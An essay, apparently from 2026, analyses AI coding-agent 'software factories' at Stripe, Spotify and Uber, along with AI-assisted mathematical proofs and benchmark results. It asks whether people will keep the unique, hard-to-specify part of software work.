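The same organisation ran a system that writes patches for security holes in open-source packages and tests each patch with a real attack. The testing part gave no verdict in 28% of reruns, and the second factory's job was to repair it. One agent grouped the failures by type of defect, another wrote fixes, a third reran the tests, a judge rejected any fix that helped only one package, and a recovery agent restarted work that had got stuck. The agents took their work from a shared database.

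| | Command-line tool | Testing system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of study | 15 days | 17 days |
| Work found | 704 issues | 134 types of defect |
| Resolved | 450 (64%) | 21 (16%) |
| Known wrong fixes | at least 25 of 450 | 3 of 14 rechecked |
| AI cost per merged change | $17 | $41 |

The percentages in the third row measure different things. Several issues can have one cause, and in the first factory 60 pull requests accounted for 40% of the fixed issues. In the second factory, each type of defect already covered a group of failures, so an agent could not clear three types with one easy change.

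The second factory also needed more help. People amended seven of its 21 fixes, and the operators stopped it on the sixteenth day. A fix helped only if the blocked work then restarted, and a sweep by the recovery agent restarted 11 of 22 stuck runs. Jiang and Lysenko don't conclude that the first design is better, because the two factories did different work. But the contrast is a reason not to expect other factories, even those with the same owner, to match the first one's numbers.

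### What Stripe sends to its agents

In early 2026, the payments company Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no code written by people, though people reviewed all of them. Stripe calls the unattended agents that write this code "minions". According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer usually starts an agent from a Slack discussion, and the agent reads the thread and returns a pull request. Typical jobs are small problems that come up while an engineer is on call, changes to internal tools, and flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code hasn't changed. InfoQ (2026) also lists bug reports and feature requests.

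Stripe's system alternates steps where the agent decides what to do, such as writing the change, with fixed steps that ordinary code carries out, such as checking the style. The company has more than three million automatic tests and runs the relevant ones on each change. If some fail, the agent gets one more attempt, and if the second round fails too, the change goes back to the engineer. According to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, further rounds bring diminishing returns.

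The agents work on isolated machines that can't reach real customer data, live payment systems or the open internet. Stripe's code moves more than $1 trillion a year, so a mistake could be very expensive. The figure of 1,300 a week is hard to put in context because Stripe doesn't say how many attempts fail or how many pull requests its engineers merge in total.

### Migrations at Spotify

Spotify had automated much of its maintenance before it used agents. Engineers wrote scripts that made the same change across thousands of programs, and since mid-2024 such changes have made up about half of the company's pull requests. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a total of more than 2.5 million automated changes, most of them merged with no person involved.

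The scripts worked well for jobs like raising a version number in a settings file, but harder changes had too many exceptions. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), a script that updates the Java packages a program uses had grown past 20,000 lines to handle them. Only a few teams had the skill to write more ambitious scripts. From February 2025 Spotify replaced the scripts for harder changes with an agent that follows written instructions, and kept the rest of the system, including the steps for finding the affected programs and getting the changes approved. Engineers now use the agent to move programs to new versions of a language, a library or a user interface. Spotify estimates that this takes 60–90% less time than writing the code by hand, but doesn't explain how it measured the saving. By March 2026 the company was merging 1,000 of these changes every ten days, according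 to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026).

Spotify limited what its coding agents did in a migration to retire two heavily used collections of user data. About 1,800 other data programs, written in three frameworks, directly depended on these collections. Two of the frameworks were used fairly uniformly across the company, but teams had used the third, Scio, in so many ways that the engineers could not write instructions to cover them all, so they left it out. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the agents also guessed wrongly at how old data fields corresponded to new ones until the engineers gave them complete tables. Where choosing a field needed judgement about how a team used the data, the engineers told the agent to leave the field unchanged and add a comment linking to a guide for people.

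The result was 240 merged pull requests and an estimated saving of ten weeks of engineering work. Spotify also estimated that the whole migration, including Scio, would take ten weeks by hand. The saving therefore seems to leave out the time engineers spent on the instructions, which took more effort than any other part, and the manual testing that the receiving teams did because most of these programs had no automatic tests.

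Spotify's engineers now open 76% more pull requests than before, and they have to review them. The company is trying to merge safe changes automatically so that people can focus on the rest. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, its agents could at first test their work only on one kind of machine, which excluded the iPhone application. By mid-2026 they could run builds on several operating systems.

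### Uber's stale switches

Uber reported in August 2026 that it attributed more than 70% of its pull requests to agents. That figure includes agents that engineers direct from their own computers, so it overstates what Uber's factory does unprompted. Uber says its automated agents review code, repair failed builds, sort alerts, investigate bugs and do many kinds of maintenance, while people review the work or take over. Software Engineering Daily's *Uber's Approach to Running a Software Factory* (2026) calls this a "supervised agent factory".

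Removing old feature flags is the clearest example of work that suits such a factory. A feature flag is a switch in the code that lets a company turn on a new feature for only some users. Once everyone has the feature, the switch and the code for the old behaviour are useless, but somebody has to remove them. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) reports that Uber's system has removed more than 16,000 of these flags. The system combines agents with an older tool that edits code by fixed rules. Each change then goes through a separate automatic check, then to the team that owns the code.

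The delivery company DoorDash has a similar system. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System*, estimate that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a flag. If that also holds at Uber, removing 16,000 flags by hand would have taken 16,000 to 32,000 hours, or roughly eight to sixteen years of one person's work. But companies had mostly not been removing them. DoorDash had more than a thousand dead flags and was creating about 2,300 new flags a month. So the agents saved less paid time than the calculation suggests, but they removed dead flags that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

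Uber also has evidence on Willison's worry about cost. Its employees' weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August, but total spending has been roughly level since April. For the same model, the cost of a session fell 52% from its June peak. Uber held down costs partly by choosing a model for each kind of work, using a benchmark. QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026) says Uber built the benchmark from 1,075 of its own merged pull requests.

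### Families of changes

Toshiba's factory depended on a family of similar products, and Jiang and Lysenko note that earlier factories generally served particular families of products or subjects. The factories at Spotify and Uber rely instead on similar changes. Removing a dead flag is much the same job in a payment program as in a map, so a factory can find repeated work in a company whose products are all different. Agents can also handle cases that are less alike, because they can read an unfamiliar case and fit the change to it. Toshiba's programmers saved time only with parts that could stay largely unchanged, and Spotify's scripts grew huge because each exception needed its own code. Too much variety is still a problem for agents, however. Spotify's agents do measurably worse where its code is least uniform, and the Scio programs were too varied for them, much as Fujitsu's factory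 was unsuited to unusual new programs.

### New products

A new product has no earlier changes for new work to resemble. According to *Designing Software for Software Factories*, whose author works on a factory at a large software company, a team should build the first 3,000 to 10,000 lines and the first few complete features alongside an agent, which takes one to three weeks. Once there are patterns to follow, the factory can take over. The clinic's developers might build booking and cancelling this way, then leave the agents to add the reminder screens and reports that use the same patterns.

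Before handing over, the team should write down the principles behind the code, how the project will probably develop, and which changes are risky. The essay suggests testing this document by letting an agent build the next three planned features without guidance, then throwing the results away and rewriting the document if they were far off. It also recommends that teams with old, tangled systems first make every change testable by an agent, and rebuild the parts where that's impossible.

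Stripe's engineers seem to disagree, since they consider agents "incredibly good" at building software from scratch and think working in a mature codebase is much harder. But they are talking about prototypes with few constraints, while the essay is about what happens when nobody guides the agents as a product takes shape.

StrongDM and a team at OpenAI are exceptions. Both started from nothing with no hand-written code, and *Harness Engineering* reports that the OpenAI team had a real product of more than a million lines after five months. They also put a lot of work into the checks and surroundings their agents needed, which is what people are advised to do first. Many teams may not need a factory. Osmani finds that ordinary coding agents with good specifications can do a surprising amount, and that a factory is worth building when requests keep arriving and the runs have to be consistent.

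The essay also recommends an exit at each stage, so that people can take over a request that the factory handles badly. Their corrections should then go into the written principles, so that the next run avoids the mistake. The author has tried letting agents make such improvements unsupervised, guided by incidents and costs, and says that each attempt so far has ended in "positive feedback slop loops". People still review every such change in detail.

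## Autumn 2026: AI on work that is not routine

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that language models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot from start to finish, and had done nearly all of it by hand. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that agents were very good at boilerplate and at anything common on the internet, because models learn from many examples of it. He called nanochat "a fairly unique repository" and said the agents kept misinterpreting it because they defaulted to the usual ways of doing things. If he was right, people would keep the unique part of software work as machines took over the routine part.

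Hacker News commenters discussed an earlier post in which Karpathy called the agents "net unhelpful" and guessed that his code was too unlike the models' training data. One objected that this was true of almost everything except to-do lists and interview puzzles.

Karpathy's opinion of the tools soon changed. Early in 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the newer models produced better work and could keep going through large, long tasks. But he was talking about programming in general, so he had not withdrawn what he said about code without precedent. Better evidence about work without precedent came in the autumn, first from mathematics.

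### New theorems

Mathematicians get little credit for proving what somebody has already proved, so research in mathematics is almost entirely unique work. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

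The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The first version had 17 million lines, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both with independent computer checks. Both versions prove the same theorem, although the first is more than 200 times as long, so a proof's length is a poor guide to its content.

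OpenAI's model worked with less guidance. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

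People chose the 4,000 problems, which mathematicians had already stated, but the models supplied new proofs. These results would refute Karpathy's remark if it had been about reasoning in general. But he was talking about code, and a program, unlike a theorem, usually has to fit its surroundings.

### What the software figures count

On 18 November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often agents complete the research tasks that its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing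 the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

These rates apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI itself warns that the rate could rise without any change in the agents if researchers learned which jobs suited them. METR had the opposite problem in its later trials, when developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped most.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. These developers also define what "mergeable" means for their project, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version. Graders score each change against weighted criteria, and a change that fails a blocking criterion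 gets zero, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 49.1% score depends on both how many changes passed every blocking criterion and how many points those changes earned, so it is not the share that maintainers would merge. The score would be about 49% if 70% of the changes passed and earned 70% of the points on average, or if half passed and earned nearly full marks. At least 49% must have passed, since no change can earn more than 100%. The standard is also stricter in places than the one the projects applied. In 80% of the tasks the reference answer differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle problems in the merged changes.

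The highest figure is for Anthropic's own code. The company reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, the share in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures count code regardless of who decided what it should do, and the two Riemann proofs show how misleading such a count can be.

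Anthropic also publishes a measure that weights tasks by the time people spend on them. By that measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The Rundown AI explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude itself produced some of the ratings. At about the same time, Claude was writing nine-tenths of Anthropic's code.

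### Familiar and new work

Karpathy argued in 2025 that models do well on familiar work and badly on new work. The mathematics results rule out a strict version of this, unless a new proof counts as familiar work because it puts familiar steps in a new order. Gabel and Su found a similar pattern in code, where almost any line already exists somewhere but most passages of a dozen lines don't. If recombining familiar steps counts as familiar work, then the clinic's rule for urgent cases is familiar too, because it is made of ordinary lines in a new order, and nothing in the booking system is new enough to stay with people.

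A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Cognition finds that models struggle with unstated constraints, such as a project's own conventions or the existing parts that a change should reuse. The agents that misread nanochat made a similar mistake when they assumed Karpathy had done things the usual way.

It is less clear that familiarity explains OpenAI's results by task type. Watching a training run is probably more repetitive than writing code to serve models, but OpenAI didn't rate the tasks by how much precedent they had. Developers have published a lot of code for serving models, so familiarity alone would suggest a success rate higher than 25% on those tasks.

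### Short and long work

Another explanation is that agents can do short jobs but lose track in long ones. OpenAI's figures give this some support, since the success rate in October was 46% for the shorter tasks and 35% for the longer ones. Agents also needed more help with long tasks. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

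But the drop is smaller than a simple model of accumulating errors would predict. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour and could never recover, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. An agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. The same calculation for March gives about 5%, and the measured figure was 13%. Agents may be recovering from some of their mistakes, or researchers may be handing over only the long tasks that look promising.

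The limit is also moving. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones seven months earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same general trend and conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

FrontierCode doesn't show whether the length of the work is what limits models. Scores fell between version 1.1 and version 2.0, from 53.3% to 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 47.5% to 26.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines on average, but the tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, so either the length or the stricter grading could explain the fall. The Riemann proof is clearer evidence against length as the limit, because a model that always lost its way in long work could hardly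 have helped produce 17 million lines in which every step is correct.

### Work that someone can check

Most of these results fit the view that machines do best when someone can check their work against a full specification. For the Riemann proof, the specification is the hypothesis written in Lean. Once people agree that this short statement and its definitions correctly express what mathematicians mean, the computer checks everything else, and nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. StrongDM tries to do something similar for software with its scenarios, but a language model judges the result.

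The clinic has no such statement of its rule for urgent cases, so a program can pass every test and still wrongly move a baby's vaccination to make room for a feverish infant. The clinic might find out only when a parent complains.

A reliable check also makes a low success rate much more useful. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a check always recognises a correct result. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

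1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 10%, twenty attempts give an 88% chance that at least one is correct. Without a check, a developer has no way to choose among them, so the chance of picking a correct one is still about 10%. A check that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones would pass 14.5% of all attempts, and about 69% of those would be correct.

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail every time at a problem that is too hard for it. Still, this helps explain how OpenAI could get so much from a model that made no progress on nine problems out of ten. But if a model got the clinic's rule right one time in ten, the clinic could not tell which attempt was right.

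GPT-6 Astra's scores on four tests fit this account. The first two are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the others from Cognition.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score | What decides whether the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, small games without instructions | 99.9% | the rules built into each game |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | 98% | one correct answer to each problem |
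| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | maintainers' criteria for merging a change |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | more of these criteria, some of them unstated in the task |

The comparison is rough because the tests also differ in subject and scoring. In the games, nobody tells the player the goal, but the model can apparently work it out as long as the game responds to each move. A missing specification may therefore matter less than missing feedback. At the clinic, feedback on a bad rule would arrive weeks later, if at all.

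Cognition draws much the same distinction within software. It considers models very good at following long, careful specifications, and gives the example of a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must replace part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, with code that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions state both conditions, and the old library provides the correct answers. FrontierCode's tasks leave more for the agent to infer. For example, a task might describe a fault in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same fault, so an agent could do what it was told and still leave the second fault unfixed.

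Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes the benchmark closest to the clinic's situation. Its tasks come from the private code of real companies and include billing customers and calculating taxes, where each company has its own rules. The benchmark tested eight combinations of model and tool on ten tasks, with eight attempts per task for each combination. Claude Fable 5.1 did best and resolved 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%), though ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The result fits Karpathy's explanation, because models can't have learned private code from the internet.

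Karpathy's trouble with nanochat also fits both explanations. The code was unusual, and everything in it had "to be very precisely arranged", as Willison quotes him. A program can run correctly without being arranged the way its author wants, and no test will show the difference unless the author writes one that checks for it.

Another reason open-ended research is hard to check is that nobody can say beforehand what a good result will look like. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that such work is still challenging for the best agents. The finding is tentative because the sample was small, and the essay acknowledges that its authors' known position in the debate about AI progress could have influenced the study.

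Machines can do more of the work when people write down what they want. FrontierCode's developers spent more than 40 hours per task turning the question "would I merge this?" into criteria that a grader can apply. The clinic would have to do the same for its rule for moving appointments, and the developers who worked on that rule spent most of their 50 hours doing so. Brooks would have called both the rule and the Riemann proof essential difficulties, since neither gets easier in a better programming language. Yet a machine could do most of the work on the proof, because people had settled in 1859 what needed to be proved.

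Agents could also help write the specification. One could read the clinic's old appointment records, draft a rule and ask the receptionists about doubtful cases. But the records include the receptionists' bad choices as well as their good ones, so somebody would still have to say which were right.

### Two claims in one slogan

The slogan "code was never the hard part" usually means both that unique work determines a project's value and that people will do that work.

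The autumn's results are mostly consistent with the first. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valuable because it is new, whoever found it. At Anthropic the amount of code rose 45-fold, while METR found, according to The Rundown AI, that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had no controlled experiment and used a different baseline from the one behind the code figure, so the two numbers can't be divided by each other. But they give no reason to think that 45 times as much code brought anything like 45 times the progress. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, much as the O-ring model predicts.

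The second claim holds up less well. Claude and OpenAI's model both did work that they could not take from an earlier project. Something similar may be happening in AI research. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. At Anthropic, Claude had been leading under 1% of research work in February.

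There is also evidence that people still do much of the unique work. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. But planning could be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it, because a decision may take one sentence and the program that carries it out thousands of lines. OpenAI also says in the report that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

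Accountability is another reason for people to keep such decisions. The clinic has to answer to parents and insurers when an appointment moves, so it would probably want a doctor to approve the rule even if an agent had drafted a better one than the staff could. People would still have the final say on the part that makes the system worth having. But if agents drafted the rule and built everything that someone could check, approving the rule and settling the doubtful cases would take far fewer than the clinic's 200 unique hours.
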